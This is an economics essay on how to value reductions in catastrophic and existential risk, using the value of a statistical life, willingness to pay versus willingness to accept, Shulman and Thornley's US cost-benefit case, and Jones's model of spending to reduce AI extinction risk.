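At $10 million a life, cutting the probability of extinction by one percentage point is worth $830 trillion, which is almost seven years of world output and more than any group of governments could collect. The same problem arises for one person. Simple multiplication implies that an American with a VSL of $10 million would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out that this is more than a year's GDP per head, about $85,000. Average consumption is lower still, at $56,000.

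The VSL is a rate for small trades, which leave a person's standard of living almost unchanged. The rate falls as she gives up more, because she would give up restaurant meals first and rent and food last, so multiplying the VSL by a large risk overstates what she would pay. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, considers the value of preventing 100,000 deaths from Covid-19, which is $1 trillion at $10 million a life. He thinks this is too large, partly because the VSL is a marginal rate and the reductions in risk were not marginal.

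### How much of one year's consumption would a person give up?

To correct the multiplication, an analyst has to assume how quickly money becomes more precious as it runs short. Economists usually assume constant relative risk aversion, a single number that fixes how fast the value of an extra dollar rises as consumption falls. Jones sets it at 2, which makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to someone whose consumption has halved. The utility of a year in which a person consumes *c* is then

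u(c) = ū − 1/c

where ū is a constant. An extra dollar adds 1/c² to utility, so a whole year's consumption, priced at that rate, is worth c × 1/c² = 1/c. If the rest of her life is worth *V* years of consumption, its utility is V/c.

Now suppose she can remove a risk of death *p* by giving up a share *x* of this year's consumption. The most she would give up is the share at which her loss this year equals her expected gain:

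1/((1 − x)c) − 1/c = p × V/c

Multiplying through by *c* and simplifying the left side gives

x/(1 − x) = pV

Straight multiplication would give x = pV. The two agree when *x* is small, because 1 − x is then close to 1.

Jones divides $10 million by $56,000 of yearly consumption and gets a *V* of around 180. (The multiple of 111 used earlier to scale across countries is lower because it divides the same $10 million by income.) For a 1% risk, *pV* is 1.8 and *x* is 1.8 ÷ 2.8, or 64%. The American would pay about $36,000, whereas the simple product is 180% of a year's consumption. For a 0.01% risk she would pay 1.8%, almost exactly the simple product. For a one-in-a-million risk, the correction lowers the payment by less than 0.02%, so it barely changes the earlier prices for reductions of that size.

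If the American value of $10 million per life is used for everyone, the implied payment becomes unaffordable at a much lower level of risk for poor people than for rich people. For someone who consumes $2,000 a year, $10 million is 5,000 years of consumption, so multiplying it by a 1-in-1,000 risk implies that he would pay five years' consumption to avoid that risk.

Under the formula, no one pays more than they have. To escape certain death, a person would give up 180/181 of the year's consumption, or 99.4%. That would leave about $310 to live on for the year, so the formula overstates what people could pay at the top of its range, because it leaves out the minimum they need to stay alive.

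Pratt and Zeckhauser's *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* describes a "dead-anyway" effect that works in the other direction. Someone who is likely to die has less reason to hold on to money and will pay more for a given reduction in that risk. Extinction would strengthen this effect, since it leaves no heirs to spend the savings. But the effect is small at the risks in question. If money is worthless after death, a 10% chance of dying raises the VSL by about a ninth.

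### Paying over ten years

Removing the risk protects the whole rest of a life, perhaps 40 years, while the calculation so far takes the entire payment out of one. If the person spreads the cost evenly over ten years, and nobody discounts, each year's sacrifice has to match only a tenth of the benefit:

x/(1 − x) = pV/10

For the 1% risk, *x* is now 15% a year, or about $8,500. Over the decade she pays 1.5 years of consumption, compared with 1.8 by straight multiplication and 0.64 if she had to pay all at once. Spreading the payments therefore restores most of the total. For a cut of 0.1 percentage points in her risk of death, she would pay just under 1.8% a year, which is only about 2% less than the amount given by straight multiplication.

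The world as a whole cannot borrow to spread the cost of a safeguard over time, as one person can. It can only build the safeguard gradually or invest less in other things. Investing less leaves later generations with a poorer economy. Present-generation accounting gives those people no weight, so it leaves out this cost, which is awkward for anyone who also cares about them. The time available also matters. If the danger is three years away and the work must be finished by then, the most people would pay to remove a 1% risk is 37.5% of consumption in each of the three years.

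### The same correction applied to Covid-19

Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, made this correction early in the pandemic. They asked what share of one year's consumption Americans would give up to avoid all the deaths, and began with straight multiplication:

share of consumption ≈ death rate × value of a year of life × years lost per victim

"Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths" values a year of life at six years of consumption. The EPA valued a life at $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, and spreading that over about 40 remaining years gives $185,000 a year, six times consumption per head at the time. Victims were mostly old and lost 14.5 years of life on average. Multiplying these figures by a death rate of 0.44%, based on antibody testing in Indiana, puts the value of avoiding the deaths at 38% of a year's consumption. This falls to 28%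 after correcting for the fact that each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. With the 0.81% death rate from an early Imperial College London study, the value is 70.5% before the correction and 41% after it.

They also compared their result with other estimates. At the higher death rate, their estimate was $6.1 trillion for 2.7 million deaths. Linda Thunström and colleagues had multiplied $10 million by 1.24 million lives to get $12.4 trillion, about twice as much for fewer than half as many deaths. The correction explains part of this gap. The rest arises because Thunström and colleagues counted every victim as if he had about 40 years left.

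A catastrophe that killed people regardless of age would take more years of life per death than Covid-19 did. If the average victim lost 40 years, avoiding a 0.44% risk would be worth 51% of a year's consumption on the same assumptions, or 106% without the correction. Hall and colleagues observe that a society could cut investment and spread the loss over several years, which would presumably give a result between their corrected and uncorrected figures. With ten equal payments and no discounting, the 28% becomes 37%, about one percentage point below the simple product.

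The size of the correction depends on the assumed risk aversion, *γ*. The general version of their formula is

x = 1 − [1 + (γ − 1)pV]<sup>1/(1 − γ)</sup>

When γ is 2, the formula reduces to the equation derived above. For a 1% risk and a *V* of 180, a γ of 3 lowers the one-year payment from 64% to 53%, and a γ close to 1 raises it to about 83%. Nobody has measured γ for sacrifices nearly this large, so the 64% is only a rough estimate.

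### Catastrophes that cost lives

In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck get a similar correction by a different method. They treat a death as equivalent to a cut in a living person's consumption, and choose the size of the cut to match the VSL. They take the VSL to be seven times what a person consumes in a lifetime, about the middle of the published range. With a risk aversion of 2, dying is then as bad as losing 87.5% of one's consumption. An event that kills 5% of the population, roughly as the 1918 influenza did, is as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption. Straight multiplication would give 7 × 5%, or 35%. As before, dividing the corrected loss by what remains (0.26/0.74) gives the uncorrected figure of about 0.35.

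They then consider pandemics that arrive at random and kill about 4% of the population on average. With a risk aversion of 3, they find that society would permanently give up about 10% of its annual consumption to eliminate pandemics that strike once every 50 years on average, and 18% if they strike every 25 years. When they cut the VSL to two or three times lifetime consumption, society would still give up 4% to 9%, which for the United States in 2018 meant $0.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year. The budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was then about $8 billion. These sums are the most that society would pay, and they cite studies suggesting that it could greatly reduce the risk for much less.

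Martin and Pindyck also object to simple totals, concluding that adding up individual values overstates what society would pay when large numbers of lives are at stake. Valuing the whole American population at the VSL gives about $3,000 trillion, roughly four times the present value of the country's GDP over the next 40 years. In the model above, though, the overstatement depends on how large a risk each person escapes and how long she has to pay, and the number of lives makes no difference on its own. The $3,000 trillion is what Americans would supposedly pay to save everyone from certain death, and no proposed safeguard does that. A measure that takes 1 in 10,000 off everyone's risk is worth very nearly 1/10,000 of that sum, because each person would pay only a percent or two of one year's consumption. Martin and Pindyck defend their own use of the VSL in much the same way, arguing that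 even a severe pandemic gives each individual only a small probability of dying.

They warn that a person might pay much more than the VSL to avoid certain death, but the one estimate they report is far lower. Hugonnier and colleagues used the health and insurance spending of about 8,000 people to estimate a VSL of $8.4 million and a maximum payment "at gunpoint" of $447,000. We would expect this gap if the rate falls as the payment grows, since people cannot pay more than they have.

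### Why several catastrophes cannot be valued one at a time

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that when a government faces several dangers, such as AI accidents, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, it can be a mistake to fund every programme that costs less than the most its citizens would pay to remove the danger in question.

In the simplest example, two disasters are certain to happen at a known future date, and each would halve consumption. Risk aversion is 2. Society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption, now and at the later date, to prevent either disaster alone. It would give up 60% to prevent both, less than the 80% obtained by adding the two figures, because further cuts hurt more once consumption has already fallen by 40%. If preventing each disaster costs 35% of consumption, each programme is worthwhile on its own. But once society has paid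 for the first, the second is worth only 33% of the remaining consumption and costs 35% of it. Preventing exactly one disaster is therefore the best option, followed by preventing both and then preventing neither.

Martin and Pindyck construct a case with three disasters in which one programme has benefits far above its cost and the other two have benefits only a little above theirs. A government that could fund just one should choose the first, but the best policy is to fund only the other two. Small programmes also interact when there are enough of them. If each costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%, society should fund only 17, however many more are available, or only nine with a risk aversion of 3.

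Their rule is that "benefits add, costs multiply", provided that the analyst measures both in utility. When risk aversion is 2, the utility benefit of a programme for which people would pay a share *w* is w/(1 − w). The equation derived earlier sets this equal to pV, so an analyst with several risks should add their pV values first and convert the total to a payment at the end. Removing a 1% risk of death from AI or a separate 1% risk from a pandemic is worth 64% of a year's consumption. Their pV values add up to 3.6, so removing both is worth 78%. For two risks of 0.01%, this method gives just under 3.5% and adding the separate payments gives just over 3.5%, so the choice of method makes little difference when the risks are this small.

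The value of removing one danger also depends on the other dangers people face. In the two-disaster example, the presence of the second disaster raises the value of preventing the first from 33% to 40%, because people who expect to be poorer have more to fear from a further loss. In the later paper, about a third of what people would pay to avoid pandemics is due to the background threat of severe recessions. Background threats of extinction lower the value instead, since someone saved from an AI accident in 2034 gains little if a nuclear war kills her in 2035.

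### Compensation for a risk that nobody agreed to

All of these figures measure willingness to pay. If a company creates the risk, it seems at least as natural to ask what it would have to pay the people it endangers. Suppose a person accepts an added risk *p* in return for a rise in this year's consumption by a share *y*. Her gain this year must equal her expected loss:

1/c − 1/((1 + y)c) = p × V/c

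which simplifies to

y/(1 + y) = pV

The left side is always less than 1, however large *y* is, so no finite payment this year is enough if *pV* is 1 or more. With a *V* of 180, that happens once the risk reaches 1/180, or about 0.56%. No payment is enough because extra money adds less and less utility. In this model, an unlimited budget for one year would add only as much utility as losing half of a normal budget would take away, and a small chance of losing 40 years of life outweighs that.

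| Risk of death | Simple product | Would pay, in one year | Would accept, in one year | Would pay, each year for ten years | Would accept, each year for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 15% | 22% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 47% | 900% | 8.3% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 180% | 64% | no finite sum | 15% | 22% |
| 5% | 900% | 90% | no finite sum | 47% | 900% |
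| 10% | 1,800% | 95% | no finite sum | 64% | no finite sum |

The cut-off is low partly because it assumes that compensation is paid over a single year. If payments are spread over ten years, it rises tenfold, to a risk of 5.6%, and 22% of normal consumption each year would compensate for a 1% risk. The cut-off also depends on risk aversion. With a risk aversion of 3, the one-year cut-off falls to a risk of 0.28%. With a risk aversion of 1, there is no cut-off, but compensating for a 1% risk would still take about five times a normal year's consumption.

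Experiments find a gap even where the model predicts almost none. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* describes a typical design, in which researchers give some people a coffee mug and ask what they would sell it for, and ask others what they would pay for one. Sellers usually want substantially more than buyers offer. A mug is a trivial part of anyone's wealth, so diminishing utility can't explain the gap. People may dislike giving up what they regard as theirs, and they presumably regard their own safety as theirs.

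Whether to use willingness to pay or willingness to accept depends on who is entitled to what. A family is entitled to its safety, so a man who wants to store explosives next to their house would have to buy their agreement. Hardly anyone would ask how much the family would pay him to stop. Most people alive have not agreed to what AI developers do, and many have never used their products, so willingness to accept seems the better measure of what the developers impose on them. Nobody sends an asteroid, so in that case the public can only decide how much of its own money to spend on deflecting it.

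There are good reasons not to apply this strictly. Every driver puts strangers at some risk without paying them, and a society that required full compensation for every such risk could not allow driving. Some people would refuse any sum, and a single refusal makes the total infinite, so a government that added up everyone's price would have to forbid nearly everything. A payment set by officials isn't consent, even if it leaves people no worse off by their own standards. These are objections to giving each person a veto, but they don't show that willingness to pay is the right substitute, since it makes the value of a person's safety depend on how much money she has.

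The choice between the two measures hardly matters for small risks, because they differ by less than 4% for a 0.1% risk paid for over ten years. They diverge for larger risks. The simple product always lies between them, so it overstates what people would pay to eliminate a risk and understates what they would accept for bearing it. The usual complaint that multiplying the VSL by a large risk exaggerates its value is therefore correct for asteroids, but in this model the simple product is too low for a risk that a developer imposes.

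Cash compensation for such a risk would be impractical. Nobody could collect it after an extinction, so developers would have to pay in advance. For a 1% risk, compensation of 22% of consumption would be about $12,300 a year for each American, or roughly $4 trillion a year in total, several times the revenue of the world's largest company. Unless the benefits of AI itself count as compensation, a developer that owes people for a risk of that size can realistically meet the obligation only by reducing the risk.

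## Is the spending in one country's own interest?

National governments pay for most public safety and answer to their own voters, and there is no world treasury to spend the sums in the last two sections. Shulman and Thornley therefore make their case for the United States alone, counting only the American lives that a set of measures would save. They still find that the benefit exceeds the cost.

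### One American's risk over ten years

Ord's estimates imply a 17% risk of global catastrophe over a century, or about 1.85% per decade, since 1 − (1 − 0.0185)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 17%. At least 5 in 9 people would die in such a catastrophe, so an American's chance of dying in one this decade is at least 5/9 × 1.85%, or 1.03%. About 6% of Americans will die of something else first, which lowers the average chance to roughly 1%. Road accidents kill about 41,000 Americans a year, or 0.12% of the population over ten years. On these numbers, an American is about eight times as likely to die in a global catastrophe as in a road accident, which Shulman and Thornley round up to ten.

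The nuclear part of this estimate is shakier than it looks. Ord's 5% is the chance of a full-scale nuclear war, and they assume that any such war would kill at least 5 billion people. They rely partly on an estimate by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez that famine after an American-Russian exchange would kill 5.5 billion on average. Shulman himself expects fewer warheads, a lower chance of nuclear winter and more successful emergency measures against starvation, and says only that the expected deaths run into billions. Without nuclear war, the risk for the decade falls to 1.35%. On the other hand, an engineered pandemic could kill 5 billion people and still leave humanity able to recover, and they add nothing for that possibility. (Ord's figures for AI and pandemics cover the loss of humanity's long-term potential, which is not the same as a count of deaths.)

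Other published estimates are similar. Forecasts on the site Metaculus put the chance of thermonuclear war before 2070 at 11%, and implied a 7.6% chance that, before 2100, an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. These are all judgments much like Ord's, so their agreement is weak evidence.

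The baseline risk doesn't appear in the benefit calculation at all. It matters because it limits how much risk there is to remove.

### The calculation

The package contains dozens of measures. Those against pandemics include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories and a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that would monitor waterways and wastewater for genetic traces of new pathogens. Those against nuclear war include taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert, keeping AI out of nuclear command systems and reviving arms-control treaties. The package also funds research on AI safety and governance.

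Shulman and Thornley add up the costs over ten years. The pandemic measures in President Biden's 2023 budget come to $176.4 billion, the observatory to $122.4 billion, and a larger staff for the Biological Weapons Convention to $0.8 billion. They allow up to $10 billion for the nuclear measures and another $10 billion for AI. The total is $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion.

They then suppose that the whole package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points:

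1. Each American's risk of death falls by 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million a life, those deaths are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting at 7% divides it by 1.07<sup>10</sup>, which leaves $646 billion.
5. About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans alive today, whose share is $517 billion.

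The benefit is 1.6 times the cost if all Americans count and 1.3 times if only those now alive do. The 80% share used for people now alive is stricter than necessary because it counts years of life, and a child born in 2030 has more years to lose than an adult. If each life counts equally, about 94% of the people alive today would still be alive in 2035, and the value would be $604 billion.

The result is less secure when the analyst values years of life. At $100,000 for a year in good health, Shulman and Thornley get a benefit of $412 billion for all Americans, barely above the rounded cost of $400 billion. For Americans now alive, the benefit is about $330 billion, which is below the rounded cost but just above the itemised cost of $319.6 billion.

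They regard most of these inputs as too pessimistic. With a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. Americans now alive would receive about $6.4 trillion of it.

### The break-even risk reduction

The break-even risk reduction is the smallest one that makes the package worth its cost. If *C* is the cost, *r* the discount rate, *N* the number of Americans and *V* the value of a statistical life, then

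break-even Δp = C × (1 + r)<sup>10</sup> ÷ (5/9 × N × V)

With the cautious inputs, this is 0.061 percentage points, about one thirtieth of the decade's estimated risk. For Americans now alive, it is 0.077 points. The table shows the result of changing one input at a time.

| Inputs | Break-even, all Americans | Break-even, Americans now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious case: $400 billion, $7 million a life, 7% | 0.061 points | 0.077 points |
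| Itemised cost of $319.6 billion | 0.049 | 0.061 |
| Discount rate of 3% | 0.042 | 0.052 |
| $11.8 million a life | 0.036 | 0.045 |
| $11.8 million a life and 3% | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| $100,000 per year of healthy life | 0.097 | 0.12 |
| $50,000 per year of healthy life | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Raising the value of a life from $7 million to $11.8 million multiplies the benefit by 1.7, and lowering the discount rate to 3% multiplies it by 1.5. Raising the assumed risk reduction from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points multiplies it by 5. The risk reduction therefore accounts for most of the difference between $646 billion and $8 trillion, and it is the only input that could plausibly be close to zero.

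### Would the package lower the risk by 0.1 points?

Shulman and Thornley illustrate this premise with their imagined worlds and say that a full defence would not fit in a chapter. Their preferred figure, a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, is also their own judgment. To achieve it, the package would have to remove 27% of the decade's estimated risk from all three dangers together, which is a lot to expect from measures that one government could fund.

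Spending alone cannot secure some of the measures. An American president can take missiles off alert, but a treaty with Russia needs Russia's agreement. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would do. Delay is also a problem, because an observatory that takes four years to build cannot prevent a pandemic in the third year, although it could still prevent pandemics after the decade ends.

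Ord raised a related objection to the version Shulman and Thornley published in March 2023. He argued that a cost-benefit analyst should test each part of a package separately, because a very good measure can make up for a poor one in the total. If the package only just passes on average and its parts differ widely, some of them must fail. He thought the United States would end up funding a notably smaller package.

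The itemised costs let us test this. The next table uses the cautious inputs, includes only Americans now alive, and spreads Ord's estimates for the century evenly over ten decades.

| Measures | Ten-year cost | Estimated risk this decade | Break-even reduction | Share of that risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | $300 billion | 0.30% | 0.058 points | 19% |
| Nuclear war | $10 billion | 0.51% | 0.0019 points | 0.4% |
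| AI | $10 billion | 1.05% | 0.0019 points | 0.2% |

Ord's suspicion was right. Pandemic measures account for 94% of the spending but address only about a sixth of the estimated risk, and they would have to remove almost a fifth of the pandemic risk to pay for themselves. The AI spending would pay for itself by removing 1/540 of the AI risk, or 1/54 if Ord's estimate of that risk is ten times too high. The premise, already weak, is therefore much weaker for the pandemic measures than for the cheaper parts of the package.

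The pandemic measures, which are the expensive part, have another justification, however. Shulman and Thornley point out that these measures would also help against pandemics like Covid-19, which the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated would cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, and the measures cost about $30 billion. The world has seen roughly one pandemic that bad per century, so the yearly risk is around 1% and the measures would have to remove a fifth of it. Shulman and Thornley think that would be easy. They don't test this claim, but past pandemics at least provide a frequency to start from. The measures would also roughly cover their cost if they removed a tenth of the risk from engineered pandemics and a tenth of the risk of another Covid-19, before discounting the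 Covid-19 benefit.

Ord also objected that analysts usually disapprove of letting speculative estimates drive large spending decisions. Thornley agreed that this was a major problem, but replied that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. However, an unbiased estimate can be too high more often than it is too low. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the package reduces risk by a full percentage point and a 90% chance that it does nothing. The unbiased estimate is 0.1 percentage points, which is too high nine times out of ten. It is still the correct number to use in a cost-benefit analysis, but a finance ministry that funds many such packages should expect most of them to achieve nothing. It is harder to establish that the estimate is unbiased, since most people who make such estimates chose the field because they found the dangers worrying.

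### Why not appeal to future generations?

Longtermists usually argue for preventing catastrophes by pointing to the people who would otherwise never be born. Shulman and Thornley think this argument justifies too much. If the loss of all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, then even a tiny reduction in its probability justifies almost any sacrifice by people now alive. A government that accepted this could pay scientists large salaries to stay out of slightly dangerous fields. It could also train colonists to live underground, cut off from everyone else, so that they could rebuild civilisation after a disaster. To pay for this, it would raise taxes on consumption and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it in place.

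They also think that a country would lose little safety by funding only the measures that pass a cost-benefit analysis, because the most effective measures against extinction already pass and additional measures tend to reduce one another's benefits. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is 1%. Safer research halves the first probability and an observatory halves the second, so either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk. Once one is in place, the other removes only 0.25. The same is true of the measures in their own package, so adding up the separate effects would exaggerate the total.

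Ord replied that hardly anyone proposes the policy they attack. A person can believe that everyone matters equally whenever they live and still think there are limits on what a government may demand of its citizens. Others care about extinction because it would break a chain of some 10,000 generations, and that concern gives them no reason to ruin the present generation. Ord's own proposals are modest. He had estimated that the world spends less than a thousandth of a percent of its output on existential risk, and he suggested raising this at least a hundredfold, perhaps eventually to 1%. The American package costs about 2% of one year's output, spread over ten years.

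Thornley conceded that some arguments based on future generations don't overshoot, but replied that a government can't use them to work out how much risk reduction a billion dollars has to buy. It can do this with the value of a statistical life, which is a real advantage. The advantage is smaller in practice, because a government can calculate the required reduction precisely and still have no way to check whether a measure achieves it.

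They also disagreed about the word "unacceptable." Ord saw nothing undemocratic in politicians leading voters towards a moral cause, as some did in opposing slavery. He agreed that halving everyone's income to remove a one-in-a-million risk would be wrong as well as unpopular. But he said a $10 million programme that saves a tenth of a statistical life would be wasteful without being an affront to democracy. Thornley accepted the example and narrowed the claim to policies that cost more than citizens would pay, both by a large factor and by a large amount of money.

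Passing a cost-benefit test doesn't make a policy popular. The package is worth about $24,000 to each American on Shulman and Thornley's preferred inputs, yet in 2022 Congress dropped a proposal to spend $2.7 billion, about $8 per person, on pandemic prevention. Ord doubted that cost-benefit arguments move voters or elected politicians much. Thornley replied that he was proposing a rule for which measures to fund, and that campaigners could use whatever reasons persuade people.

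### Paying for the sake of the future

Some measures would greatly benefit the long-run future but do little for people now alive. The main example is a refuge, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. A refuge fails a test based on lives saved because it would save only a tiny share of the population.

Shulman and Thornley propose including altruistic willingness to pay, the most that citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argued for this in 2017, on the grounds that people are worse off when others violate something they care about. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. This approach still counts only what living people want and gives future people no weight of their own.

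American agencies have done something similar. The Justice Department counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. When it wrote rules for prisons, it estimated what the public would pay to prevent rape. A federal appeals court rejected a measure of environmental damage because it left out the value people place on wilderness they never expect to visit.

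A standard objection is that altruistic people care about the costs to others as well as the benefits. If my neighbour pays taxes for her own safety, my pleasure at her safety and my regret at her tax bill cancel out, and counting only the pleasure leads to overspending. Shulman and Thornley answer that future generations won't pay for the refuges, so no cost to them cancels the benefit.

Measuring this willingness to pay is harder. In a survey Shulman and Thornley cite, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were also told to assume a very good future. Shulman and Thornley take this as a sign that longtermist arguments could persuade many people. The results also suggest that answers depend heavily on how researchers frame the question,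 which makes it hard to settle on a single dollar figure.

### Measures that no country would buy alone

The American calculation includes only American lives. Cutting the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would prevent at least 5 million expected deaths worldwide, and fewer than 4% of those are American. A government that counts only its own citizens will therefore reject measures that are well worth their cost when everyone is counted.

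Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 points. It is worth $646 billion to the United States, or $517 billion to Americans now alive, so the country should not buy it alone. If each country's value of a statistical life is proportional to its income, as in the income-scaled totals above, the measure is worth around $2.6 trillion to the world, because the United States earns about a quarter of world income. On that assumption, the measure is worthwhile for a coalition whose combined income is at least about one and a half times America's. The United States and the European Union together would be enough. If every country joined and paid in proportion to its income, the United States would pay $250 billion for a benefit worth $646 billion.

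In general, the United States alone should pay up to $6.5 billion for each thousandth of a percentage point reduction in global catastrophic risk, while the world should pay up to $26 billion. A measure costing between those amounts is worth buying for the world as a whole but not for any single country. Each government would also prefer to let the others pay, since its country benefits from the lower risk either way.

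Smaller countries have even less reason to act alone. Ord calculated that the $400 billion American package would fail a cost-benefit test in Britain by a factor of about 25, because Britain has a fifth as many people and, on his rough figures, values each life at a fifth as much. The shortfall is smaller on the cautious inputs. With 69 million people and £2 million a life, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth £77 billion before discounting and £39 billion at a 7% discount rate. The package costs roughly £300 billion, so it fails by a factor of about eight, or about five at the Treasury's new 3% rate. Britain could buy a smaller package, but it would presumably also remove less risk.

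Thornley answered that such countries could join a coalition. Ord replied that treaties are notoriously hard to achieve even when all sides would gain, and that if the case depends on them, the claim that governments never need to look beyond cost-benefit analysis is less plausible. Thornley pointed to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. According to Sunstein, cutting those chemicals was in America's interest even if no other country did so, and America gained more when others took part. That precedent fits the $400 billion package, which passes a cost-benefit test for the United States alone. It gives little support to the $1 trillion measure, which is worth funding only if other countries contribute.

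### May American agencies count foreign lives?

Shulman and Thornley suggest that the United States should also give some weight to people abroad. They cite the Biden administration's social cost of carbon, which estimated the harm from each extra ton of carbon dioxide and included harm to other countries. The administration went further in its 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the regulators' handbook. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that the administration kept a global viewpoint in some cases in the final text and told agencies to consider all relevant effects, including a rule's effects on Americans through its impact on foreign entities.

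Neither precedent is still in force. The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, an executive order of 31 January 2025, directed the budget office to bring back the 2003 version of the handbook. Under that version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, an analysis should focus on domestic rather than global effects. The 2003 default discount rates of 3% and 7% are also back, so the cautious rate in the American calculation is official again.

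Executive Order 14154 disbanded the interagency group that set the social cost of carbon and withdrew its estimates. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (May 2025) then told agencies to limit any consideration of greenhouse gases to domestic effects unless the law requires more. It also told them not to put a dollar value on the harm, even when they have to estimate the emissions, saying the uncertainties are too great.

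Most of the catastrophe package is spending rather than regulation, and a separate handbook, Circular A-94, covers federal programmes. OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) replaced the handbook's 2023 edition with the 1992 edition.

Some people outside the administration also support the domestic focus. *Advice on Guidance Peer Review of Draft Circular A-4 Regulatory Analysis*, by an expert reviewer of the 2023 draft, recommends that the main analysis cover citizens and residents within the country's borders. The reviewer accepts that counting global benefits could make international agreements more likely, but considers the gain uncertain because it depends on negotiation and compliance. Viscusi, another reviewer, asked agencies to report domestic benefits separately alongside any global ones. For the $1 trillion measure, separate reporting would show Congress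 what Americans get for their money and what depends on other countries paying their share.

These changes do not affect the $646 billion, which includes no foreign lives. Another change weakens the claim that governments need only extend a method they already use. Shulman and Thornley note that American presidents since Reagan have required cost-benefit analysis of major regulations and that courts have struck down rules for neglecting it. *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) reports that since January 2025 the administration has told agencies to repeal or cut back existing rules based on whether a statute requires them, without regard to costs and benefits. Agencies can still run the calculation, but a favourable result now has less influence on federal decisions.

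A purely domestic analysis could still count foreign lives through altruistic willingness to pay, since Posner and Sunstein include concern for citizens of other nations among the commitments that count. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points prevents about 4.8 million expected deaths outside the United States. If Americans would pay $70,000 to prevent each death, 1% of the lowest value they place on their own lives, the benefit rises by $337 billion, or $171 billion after ten years' discounting at 7%. Before discounting, that is about $1,000 per American, which is not enough to justify the $1 trillion measure. The measure would need about twice that sum even if all Americans alive in 2035 count.

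## What share of national income should go to reducing AI risk?

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a list of measures is worth its known price. Charles Jones instead asks how much a society should spend. In a March 2025 working paper, he concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the existential risk from AI is justified in most of the cases he considers, with no weight given to future generations.

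### Consumption or mitigation

Jones imagines one representative person who earns an income *y* over the coming period. She divides it between consumption *c* and mitigation *x*, meaning anything that lowers the risk. At the end of the period AI kills everyone with probability δ(*x*). If it doesn't, the danger is over and she lives out the rest of her life, which has a utility of *W*. She chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

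u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βW

Here β is a discount factor. She should keep spending until the last dollar costs her as much utility as it gains:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βW

The left side is the utility she would get from consuming that dollar. The right side is the amount by which the dollar lowers the risk, multiplied by what survival is worth to her. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by u′(c)c gives a more readable version, in which *s* is the share of income that goes to mitigation:

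s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

*V* is the value of the rest of her life in years of consumption, around 180 as before. The new term, η, is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Without η, the formula is the earlier one for what a person would pay to remove a risk completely.

Jones fills in numbers that he regards as low. He takes the risk to be 1% and the effectiveness to be 0.01:

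0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

An effectiveness of 0.01 means that raising the mitigation budget by 1% would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%, a reduction of one in a million. Jones calls this plausible but gives no evidence for it. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari writes the same step as a dollar amount per person, 0.01 × $100,000, and puts two question marks over it.

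### The baseline

Effectiveness changes as spending grows, so Jones also specifies how the risk responds to money:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ<sub>0</sub> + φδ<sub>0</sub> × e<sup>−αx</sup>

Spending can reduce only the second part of the risk, which falls quickly at first and then more slowly as spending rises.

| Parameter | Meaning | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ<sub>0</sub> | Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0 to 2% |
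| φ | Share of that risk that unlimited spending would remove | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| T | Years until the danger arrives, during which people pay | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| V | Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |

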